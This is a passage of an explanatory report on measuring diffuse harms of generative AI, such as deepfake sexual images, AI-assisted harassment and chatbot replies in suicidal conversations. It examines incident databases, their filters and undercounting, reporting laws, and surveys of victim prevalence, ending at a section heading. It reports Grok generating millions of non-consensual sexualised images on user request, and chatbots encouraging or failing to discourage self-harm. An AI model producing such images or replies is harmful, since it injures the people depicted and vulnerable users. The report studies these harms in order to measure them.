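# Measuring the widespread harms of generative AI that incident reports miss

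## What is a diffuse harm, and what would it take to measure one?

Some of the harm from generative AI takes the form of events with a date, a place and a victim, and usually a news story. Researchers and volunteers collect reports of these in public incident databases. Each report describes one identifiable event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Diffuse harm is spread over many people or many small events, so single cases are rarely noticed. Examples are sexual images made without consent, AI-assisted harassment, chatbot replies that make a crisis worse, and lower trust in what people see and read. No institution keeps a full count of any of these. Three cases, one well recorded and two not, illustrate why.

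On the evening of 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 miles an hour, killing a woman inside. The car's software is not generative AI, but the crash shows how thoroughly an AI incident can be recorded. A day later it appeared in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, as *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026). The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, lists it as *Incident 1552* (2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report specified crashes involving driver assistance within five days of learning of them. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, published preliminary findings in under four weeks. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged the car's self-driving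 mode and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, whereas the OECD entry had linked the death directly to Autopilot. Even with vehicle data and camera footage, the part that AI played is still under investigation.

A pupil may never find out that classmates ran her photograph through a "nudify" app and shared the result in a private chat, in which case she reports nothing. A case in Pennsylvania nearly went undetected in this way. Two boys at Lancaster Country Day School exchanged altered pictures of girls in a private chat on Discord. When the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office announced charges in December 2024, it said the activity came to light because one of the boys sent an image to a different chat room, apparently by mistake, in November 2023. The school received an anonymous tip that same month but did not notify the police, and the criminal investigation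 began after parents did. Detectives eventually identified 60 victims, many of whom might never have known about the pictures if that image had not reached the second chat room.

A last example is a reader who has seen enough convincing fakes to trust every photograph slightly less, including genuine ones. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event, a definition that its editors McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. The reader's loss of trust doesn't fit this definition because no single event caused it. The loss may matter mainly when many people share it and true photographs persuade fewer of them. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, treats harm to society as a separate kind of harm and objects that legal assessments of AI look primarily at effects on individuals and groups.

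### Why a harm goes unrecorded

Four separate obstacles are at work in these cases, and each calls for a different method.

Some harms are private. For example, someone may tell nobody that a chatbot encouraged their suicidal thoughts. But they know what happened, so researchers can ask about it in an anonymous survey.

A harm may also be small for each person. One reader's lost trust is not worth a complaint, and measuring such a small effect takes a large sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents, names growing dependency and subtle persuasion as harms to children that rarely produce a discrete reportable event. The law can add to the problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents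 together. EU rules, by contrast, require banks and other financial firms to aggregate computer incidents that share a root cause.

Some harms are hard to trace to AI. For example, people distrusted photographs before image generators existed, and a larger survey will not show how much of the current distrust AI caused. Measuring that requires comparing people who saw AI-generated content with similar people who did not.

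Finally, victims may not know that the images exist. Even a private, well-designed survey of victims will miss these cases, so researchers have to ask potential perpetrators or search for the images.

### The vocabulary of measurement

The terms below come mostly from epidemiology, the study of how disease spreads through populations. The examples share one invented school district.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a district of 10,000 pupils |
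|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of a population affected at a given time or within a stated period | Classmates have at some time made fake nudes of 200 pupils: 2% |
| Incidence | The number of new cases in a stated period | 50 pupils become victims for the first time this year: 50 cases a year |
| Exposure | How many people, uses or pieces of content had the opportunity for the harm to occur | 8,000 pupils have photographs online that others could alter; 50 new cases among them is 6.25 per 1,000 |
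| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a survey question or classifier detects | 120 of the 200 victims answer "yes" to a survey: 60% |
| False positive rate | The share of non-cases that a survey question or classifier wrongly counts as cases | 98 of the 9,800 other pupils answer "yes" by mistake: 1% |
| Attribution | Establishing that AI caused or worsened a harm that might have happened anyway | Harassment drives 50 pupils to change school this year, against 30 a year before the apps existed: AI may account for 20, if nothing else changed |

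Researchers use the term burden for how bad a harm is, which none of these other terms captures. Burden combines the number of people affected with the severity and duration of the harm. If 10,000 people are upset for a day and 50 people are upset for a year, the smaller group has more total days of distress (18,250 against 10,000), before accounting for severity.

### One event, many numbers

A count also depends on the unit counted. The Lancaster case has two perpetrators and 60 victims. A search of Discord records found 347 images and videos. Prosecutors charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, one for each victim under 18. The first complaint on record is a single anonymous tip. The incident databases each record the whole case as one entry: the OECD's *AI Deepfake Porn Scandal at US School* (2025) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1623* (2026). The second entry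 gathers eight news reports and dates from August 2026, nearly three years after the discovery. Nobody has published how many times the images and videos were viewed.

Even the count of victims changed. Early news reports in the AI Incident Database's entry gave it as more than 20 girls, then more than 50. When the boys received probation in March 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reported at least 59 girls under 18 and other victims whom the authorities had not identified.

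The choice of unit changes what a trend means. If the boys had made another hundred pictures of the same girls, the number of images would have risen by more than a quarter, but the number of victims would have stayed the same. In January 2026, TIME cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. This is a count of images, and it doesn't show how many people were depicted or how many people viewed them.

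Social media companies often prefer to count views. Facebook (2019) uses "prevalence" for the share of all content views that fall on violating material, reasoning that content does harm by being seen and that one post may reach millions while another reaches nobody. (Elsewhere in this report, the word has its epidemiological meaning, a share of people.) That reasoning suits a viral falsehood better than a fake nude. Two boys looking at pictures in a private chat add almost nothing to a platform's views, but the victims in Lancaster were harmed largely because the pictures existed at all, and they described anxiety attacks, trouble with schoolwork and fear that the images would resurface.

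### The denominator problem

A rate is a count divided by exposure. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that most statistics on AI harm lack a measure of exposure. If reports double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. The same explanations could apply to TIME's report that incidents involving malicious users of AI had risen eightfold since 2022.

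The number of reports equals the number of uses, times the harms per use, times the share of harms that people report. In the invented example below, reports triple even though the tool causes fewer harms per use.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the tool | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | × 4 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 1,000 | 500 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
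| Share of harmful events reported | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Reports | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

An observer who has only the bottom row cannot work out the others. Year 2 would also have produced 300 reports if only harm per use had tripled, if only the number of uses had tripled, or if only the share of harmful events reported had risen from 10% to 30%. Knowing the number of uses helps but isn't enough, since reports per million uses fall by only a quarter, from 100 to 75, when the true rate of harm halves. Measuring diffuse harms therefore takes more than a count of uses, because reports capture an unknown fraction of the harmful events. More people are also hurt in year 2 even though the rate falls, because the number of harmful events doubles.

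*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conversational AI encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who sought support about them. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The estimated number of conversations in which such harm could occur tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to a third.

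Mengesha and colleagues estimated these totals from proxy measures, countable things that stand in for what nobody can count directly. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to every chatbot. They then multiplied by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests, which used conversations that the company described as challenging. The estimated fall in the rate therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's test results. The estimated growth in use is better supported, though it too involves interpolation and an assumed US share. With rough allowances for error, their model gave a 59% weight to the interpretation that use was rising while harm per use fell.

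Rates work best in road traffic, where regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Santoro notes that there is no agreed denominator for deepfakes. It could be all synthetic files, all the people who see them, or all the situations in which one could do damage. In hospitals, it could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision the system informs, or every patient encounter in which it is active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injury may look like a rare failure or a common one depending on the denominator. Santoro also distinguishes counting bad outcomes from establishing their cause. Even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not show whether AI caused them. That would require a comparison with unassisted care.

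### What companies know, and what others can piece together

The companies that run these systems hold much of the missing information. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, complained that the debate on AI harms was "happening in a data vacuum". They wanted AI companies to publish transparency reports, as social media platforms do. For each category of harmful output, a report would define the category, explain how the company detects it, state how often it occurred, and assess how well filters and enforcement worked. They did not see cost as a great obstacle, because estimating a frequency takes only a small sample of conversations. Software could do the first sort, and people could judge the hard cases. They conceded that the approach could not cover models that users run on their own machines.

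OpenAI partly answered that call in October 2025, when it published figures on suicidal conversations. But in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), including Kapoor, gave 13 companies an average transparency score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The use and impact of released models were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also lost points.

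Regulation will not fill the gap soon. Santoro expected mandatory incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from August 2026. That duty applies mainly to high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed its rules for them to 2027 or 2028, according to a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports will go to authorities that have no mandate to combine or publish them.

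Outside researchers use several kinds of evidence. Incident databases, drawn mostly from news coverage, provide details of individual cases and a lower bound on their number. Surveys can detect private harms if respondents know of them and will admit to them. Samples of platform content can reveal images that their subjects have never seen. Complaint records, such as reports to hotlines, count the cases that somebody discovered and thought worth reporting. Company analyses of conversations cover exchanges that outsiders cannot read, but use categories that the company chose. Experiments that show AI content to some people and not to others give the most direct evidence of whether AI caused a harm, though usually for a small group over a short time.

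## Why do incident databases miss these harms?

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both turn news stories into incident reports. The database uses people to do this and the monitor uses software, so their totals mean different things.

Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database. Its editors check whether the story fits the database's definition of an incident and file stories about the same event under one number. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Just 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors seem to submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some run keyword searches. Coverage therefore depends a good deal on what a hundred or so people happen to read.

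What the database records also depends on what its editors look for. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted one editor to search back through the local press (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 concern that small country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch has 12 incidents of synthetic sexual abuse and 18 involving robots, self-driving vehicles and other physical systems, but these figures don't show which kind of harm is more common.

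The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automates the work. A news platform called Event Registry supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and a language model sorts the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event may become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. For example, news coverage of a criminal case can run from an arrest to a sentencing two years later.

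Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and its *Large language model developers* page now lists incident 1783. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and about 17,000 entries by mid-September. Its hazards from September 2026 include a bank chief's warning that AI could bring large job cuts and a dispute over whether AI might crash the price of bitcoin, so its larger total doesn't mean it records more harms. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share depends on the volume of news, so it can't show whether harm per use has fallen.

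### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a database. The Lancaster school case passed all six, but nearly failed several.

The first is detection, which means somebody has to notice the harm. In Lancaster, that happened because a boy sent an image to the wrong chat room. The second is attribution, which means someone has to recognise that AI was involved. A convincing fake nude can pass for a real photograph. Then a record has to exist and survive, which is less likely when the only trace is a deleted message. Disclosure requires the person who holds the record to report it, and the Lancaster school did not tell the police about the tip it received. Capture requires a database to pick up the report, which took the AI Incident Database nearly three years in the Lancaster case. Finally, the event has to fall within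 the database's scope. A gradual loss of trust in photographs usually doesn't, even if it meets the other conditions.

The table below uses invented rates to follow two harms through the filters. One is public and dramatic, such as a robotaxi collision, and the other is private, such as a fake nude that circulates among classmates. Each percentage is a share of the cases that passed the filter above it.

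| Filter | Public harm: share passing | Cases left | Private harm: share passing | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 70% | 7,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,100 | 80% | 5,600 |
| Recording | 90% | 7,290 | 60% | 3,360 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 6,561 | 50% | 1,680 |
| Capture | 90% | 5,905 | 50% | 840 |
| Scope | 90% | 5,314 | 90% | 756 |

Each filter removes at most half of the private cases that reach it, but together the filters remove more than 92% of the private cases. The two harms are equally common in this example, but a researcher comparing the database entries would think the public one was seven times as common. The filters therefore distort the ranking of harms as well as the totals.

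Fixing only one filter also has a limited effect. If everyone who held a record of a private case disclosed it, the final number would only double, to 1,512. That number counts individual cases, but the databases usually record events, which can each include many cases, as with Lancaster's 60 victims.

Nobody knows the real rates at which harms get into incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate them, but they do judge which harms are likely to get in. A shocking reply from an American chatbot has a good chance if it goes viral. In their example of a harm that is unlikely to be recorded, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the operator eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

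### What researchers found in the entries

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both curated by hand. It excluded the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers recorded who was harmed in each incident, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, more than any other failure, while false statements by the AI contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes.

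An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. They may be right, but the filters would produce some of this pattern anyway, because a user's growing dependence on a chatbot is slow and private, unlike a public deepfake of a politician. Li and colleagues point out that dependence, isolation and weaker critical thinking may fall largely on users and are unlikely to appear in the databases. They also suspect that deepfakes get too much coverage and that people hide unauthorised use of AI at work or university. They say their dataset probably doesn't represent the range of harms or how often they occur.

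The larger study of children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use and 69 for self-harm. The researchers caution that this ranking reflects which harms are publicly reported, not which are greatest.

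Their coding scheme also included "erosion of trust in public information" as a possible harm to society, but the coders never used it. Each incident could have only one code for harm to society, so some of the 1,331 may have damaged trust as a secondary effect. Even so, anyone who used this dataset to set priorities would find no incidents coded as eroding trust. The coding is also somewhat uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, a standard measure of agreement between coders (where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

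Better news coverage would not solve every problem, because some events are themselves ambiguous. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues found such ambiguities in a review of more than 750 incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor could also count the scandal as one incident or as one per family, which would give very different totals.

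Editors also can't write a separate entry for every repeated mistake, since a chatbot with millions of users can make the same one thousands of times. The AI Incident Database calls a case a "variant" if it has the same cause, system and type of harm as a known incident. Users can add variants beneath the original entry, even when no newspaper has covered them.

Harm to society as a whole is even harder to record as an incident. One entry concerns an allegation that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to viewers who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues think it is unclear whether those viewers were directly harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society. The database accepts such cases, but its editors find them the hardest to analyse and compare. Some facts may also be impossible to recover, such as whether a harm would have happened without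 the AI. Paeth and colleagues expect such gaps to remain even if the law requires reporting.

### Millions of images, a handful of entries

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public replies. By one estimate, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

The main record of this, *Incident 1329* in the AI Incident Database, combines 29 reports into one incident. The *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) for November 2025 to January 2026 lists it among 108 incidents. Counting incidents gives it the same weight as another on that list, in which a robotaxi ran over a cat.

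The editors later gave separate numbers to some parts of the story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1385* covers Grok's images of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis, and an editor's note describes it as part of Incident 1329. *Incident 1511* covers requests to reveal redacted women and children in photographs from the Epstein files, based on 31 requests that the investigative group Bellingcat reviewed. Incident 1329 has a space for variants but lists none.

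The OECD's software did the reverse and split the episode into at least ten entries. They run from *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), dated 2 January, to *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), dated 3 February. The four-day window can explain why January's news and February's are in separate entries, but not why *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash* (2026) is separate from *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026), since they are dated one day apart. The estimate of 3 million images is the subject of *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, but many of the articles in another entry, *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content*,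 also report it.

The number of entries in either database is a poor guide to the scale of the episode. If Grok had made 30,000 images instead of 3 million, similar headlines could have produced a similar number of entries. A reader who opens the right entry will find the 3 million estimate, but it came from outside the database.

The Grok case was also unusually easy to detect because the images appeared publicly on a large platform, beneath people's photographs, where those people could see them. Most nudify apps deliver their images privately to the person who asked for them.

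### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could in principle reach cases that journalists never hear about, but the existing laws on AI incidents are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting rules outside the jurisdictions with these laws as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Postponed with the other high-risk rules, to 2027 or 2028 |
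| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2027 |

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Grok images would not meet this threshold, however many people they distressed. A series of suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not meet it either, because each death is a separate event. New York's law similarly focuses on catastrophe.

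The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One suicide could therefore count if the company learned of it and accepted a link to its model, but a thousand conversations that each left a user somewhat worse off probably would not. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Article 73 covers high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not most everyday use of chatbots and image generators.

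These laws mainly affect the disclosure filter. They do little for a victim who doesn't know an image exists, or for a family that never learns what a relative told a chatbot. They also add little to the public databases, because the two state laws, like the EU's, don't require anyone to publish the reports.

### What the databases are good for

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's founder, Sean McGregor, defend using incident databases to set lower bounds on harm. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates is likely to understate the total.

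Their search for chatbot cases involving suicide or self-harm in 2025 shows how much cleaning incident data needs. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for the US. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three cases remained, involving four people. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, six of them about individuals. But its automated tally of harms ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas. A lower bound of four people is defensible if the allegations are true, but it is of little help in judging a problem that they put at about 4 million conversations. They accept that estimates have to come from surveys and company data when a harm is very private, or as widespread as sexual deepfakes.

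The databases are more useful for learning how harm happens. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* traces a case from Almendralejo in Spain, where pupils used a nudify app on ordinary photographs of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so age checks and warnings meant to keep its users safe could not have protected them. Li and colleagues found that when lawyers filed invented citations, the harm required both the AI's error and the lawyer's failure to check it. A survey that only counts the people affected cannot provide this detail.

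Incident reports can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to ask about. Li and colleagues built their list of harms from earlier research and had to add one, "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated stories that they closed their online submissions. Another such harm may be the missing-pet scam in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026. Scammers sent a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, an AI-generated image of their missing puppy and demanded money for a vet. A family in Deltona, also in Florida, reported the same trick three months later. These two entries justify a question in the next fraud survey, but they don't show how many pet owners have paid.

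## How many people say AI was used to make sexual images of them?

Surveys can find private cases that incident databases miss, as long as victims know about the images and are willing to say so. Since 2023, researchers have asked adults in 11 countries whether AI was used to make sexual images of them, and have asked similar questions of children and teenagers in 12 countries.

Such surveys can only count images of real people. Döring and Le (2026) distinguish deepfake pornography, which uses a real person's likeness, from purely synthetic pornography, which resembles no real person. Purely synthetic pornography may still do harm, but there is no depicted person to survey.

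### Two surveys of adults

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited at least 1,600 people from its panels in each of ten countries: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Overall, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography since turning 18, and 1.8% said they had made it, shared it or threatened to share it.

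The survey first asked about sexual images of any kind that someone had taken, made, shared or threatened to share without consent. It then asked people who said the material was digitally altered whether it included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. The 2.2% includes only those who answered "yes" to the last question. It excludes people who were depicted only in still images, such as those made with a nudify app, and people who knew of a fake video but couldn't tell whether AI had made it.

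Among all respondents, 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake of them, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to. These figures add up to 3.7%, but only 2.2% of respondents reported at least one of these acts, so many victims experienced more than one.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 2.6%, nearly twice as wide as a simple random sample of this size would give. This is probably mainly because Umbach and colleagues weighted each country by its population, so one American answer counts for roughly 50 times as much as one Danish answer. The 2.2% estimate therefore depends heavily on about a tenth of the respondents.

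In November 2026 a team led by RMIT University in Melbourne published a much higher figure. It found that 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). This included making or altering an intimate image with AI, sharing one, or threatening to release one. The rate was 7.7% in Australia, and across the three countries it was 10.2% for men and 3.8% for women. Younger people, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds also reported more abuse, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026).

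The data are older than the headlines, as RMIT University's project page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, dates the project to 2024. The page lists Google as both funder and research partner. The team had already used data from the same 7,231 respondents in other papers, including one on perpetrators and a study of public attitudes, *It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026).

For the survey used in the perpetrator study, the market research company Sago recruited about 2,400 people from its online panels in each country, according to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026). One question was how many times, since turning 18, respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. Both photographs and videos counted.

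3.2% said they had used AI to make such images, or had shared or threatened to share AI-made ones. Another 1.4% said they had done the same with images altered by other means, and 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved. If some perpetrators are unsure, victims must be even less sure, because they usually see only the finished picture. So when a survey asks victims whether AI was used, some of their answers are guesses.

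The lead author, Nicola Henry, told The Queenslander that the true scale may be greater because some victims may never find out. This is plausible because perpetrators most often said they created deepfakes to experiment with the technology or to show off, and they can do either without telling the person in the picture.

### From 11,000 children to 1.2 million

The best-known figure for children comes from *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, a statement UNICEF issued in February 2026. It estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of these countries, the rate was 1 in 25.

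The data come from Disrupting Harm, a project that UNICEF runs with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed households, aiming to cover at least 91% of each country. In each country they questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or caregivers. The figure of 1.2 million children is a projection from the answers of the roughly 11,000 children who took part, although UNICEF said in its statement that the 1.2 million had "disclosed" the abuse.

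To make it, UNICEF combined each country's survey result with UN population figures for 2024 and an estimate of how many children use the internet. For each country the calculation is:

*children aged 12 to 17 × share who use the internet × share who report a deepfake*

Adding up the countries gives the total. The table below applies this method to three invented countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
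|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 12 to 17 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share who use the internet | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Internet-using children | 8,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 475,000 |
| "Yes" answers among 1,000 surveyed | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Estimated victims | 320,000 | 36,000 | 19,000 |
| Children represented by each "yes" | 8,000 | 1,800 | 475 |

The total is 375,000 victims, and Country A accounts for 85% of them. Countries A and C have the same rate, and 40 children in each answered "yes", but one more "yes" would add 8,000 children to the total in A and only 475 in C. A total for 11 countries can likewise depend mostly on the answers of a few dozen children in the most populous countries.

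The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the rate and *n* the sample size. For a country with a rate of 1 in 25 (*p* = 0.04) and a sample of 1,000, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.8% to 5.2%. In Country A, that is roughly 220,000 to 420,000 victims.

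The real interval is probably wider. Household surveys usually question several families in the same area, and neighbours' children tend to have more in common than children picked at random. If this doubled the variance, the interval for a country at 4% would run from 2.3% to 5.7%.

The true number could be lower than UNICEF's "at least" 1.2 million, because that figure is a central estimate, which chance or mistaken answers could have made too high. "At least" is still reasonable in one sense, because the total leaves out children under 12, children who don't use the internet and children who don't know about the images.

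The past year may also have ended much earlier for children in some countries than in others. Research for the project in Pakistan ran from 2023 to 2025, according to Safe Online (2026), the fund that pays for Disrupting Harm. The estimate is not global. It comes from the project's second phase, whose countries include Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, Jordan and Morocco, according to Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm*. It excludes the 12 countries of the first phase, such as Kenya and Thailand.

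By 2026 the project had released 21 national reports, according to UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm* page. Their headline figures cover much more than deepfakes. In Brazil, for example, 19% of children aged 12 to 17 had experienced technology-facilitated sexual exploitation or abuse within a year. Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm Brazil media FAQ* (2026) lists eight experiences that the survey covered, from unwanted sexual comments to livestreamed abuse. Fake AI-generated images are just one of the eight, so 19% is far too high as a rate of deepfake abuse.

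### A different "1 in 25" in Australia

*AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for Australian teenagers, based on a nationally representative survey from March and April 2026. Almost 2,000 people aged 16 to 18 answered questions about whether, before they turned 18, anyone had shared a sexual image of them without consent or an adult had made sexual requests of them online.

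Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that at least 1 in 25 teenagers had experienced AI-related online sexual victimisation or had a close friend who had, and that AI was involved in more than a quarter of image-sharing cases.

This is the same fraction that UNICEF gave for some countries, but UNICEF's rate covers only a child's own experience in the past year, while the Australian rate covers a whole childhood and includes close friends. Including friends can raise the figure several times over. Suppose every teenager has five close friends, victims always tell them, and cases occur at random. If 0.7% of teenagers were victims, about 4% would either be victims or have a close friend who was. In practice, many victims don't tell their friends, and cases cluster in the same schools and friendship groups, so the share of teenagers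 who are victims could be higher than 0.7% for the same 4%.

The Australian definition of AI is also broad: the description participants read included voice changers and chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as image generators. If an adult used a cloned voice to approach a child, the case could count as AI-related even if the adult made no images. But the question about images is about sharing, so it could miss a fake nude that its maker kept private.

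### Why 2.2% and 7% do not make a trend

| Survey | Respondents | What counts as a case | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in ten countries, from YouGov panels, 2023 | Someone made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video | Since age 18 | 2.2% |
| RMIT-led survey | 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the US, from Sago panels | Someone made, shared or threatened to share an AI-made photograph or video | Since age 18 | 7% |
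| UNICEF | About 11,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries, from household samples | Someone turned the child's picture into a sexual deepfake | Past year | 1 in 25 in some countries |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18, 2026 | AI-related sharing of sexual images or sexual requests by an adult, including a close friend's experience | Before age 18 | At least 1 in 25 |

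The two adult surveys do not establish that victimisation has tripled, because the second survey dropped eight countries, added Britain, used a different company's panels and counted still pictures.

Australia was in both surveys, so comparing its two results removes the effect of changing countries. Its rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the sampling error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points with simple random samples of 1,600 and 2,400. But counting photographs as well as videos could explain nearly all of the rise. If only half of Australia's deepfake victims in 2023 had been depicted in a video, including photographs would have raised that year's rate to 7.4%.

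Perpetrators' answers give even less support for a tripling. The overall rate rose from 1.8% to 3.2%, but in the United States it was 2.6% both times, even though the later survey also covered photographs. In Australia it rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. Weighted by population, the combined rate for the two countries rose only from about 2.6% to 2.7%. Almost all of the overall rise therefore comes from the change in which countries were surveyed, with Britain's 6.1% raising the later figure. The number of victims could still have risen, because each perpetrator may now target more people and some may lie about what they have done.

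Both studies asked about everything since the respondent's 18th birthday, so the share reporting abuse could rise between two identical surveys even if the rate of new victims stayed the same. If 1% of adults became victims for the first time each year, roughly 1% would report it after one year, 2% after two and 3% after three. A better test would repeat the same questions in the same countries, ask only about the past 12 months, and separate photographs from videos.

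Cubitt and colleagues have the beginnings of such a series. They reused questions from a 2021 study in which 7.6% of participants said someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent before they were 18. The 2021 study provides no baseline for AI, but results from a third round could be compared with those from 2026.

### More male victims, worse effects on women

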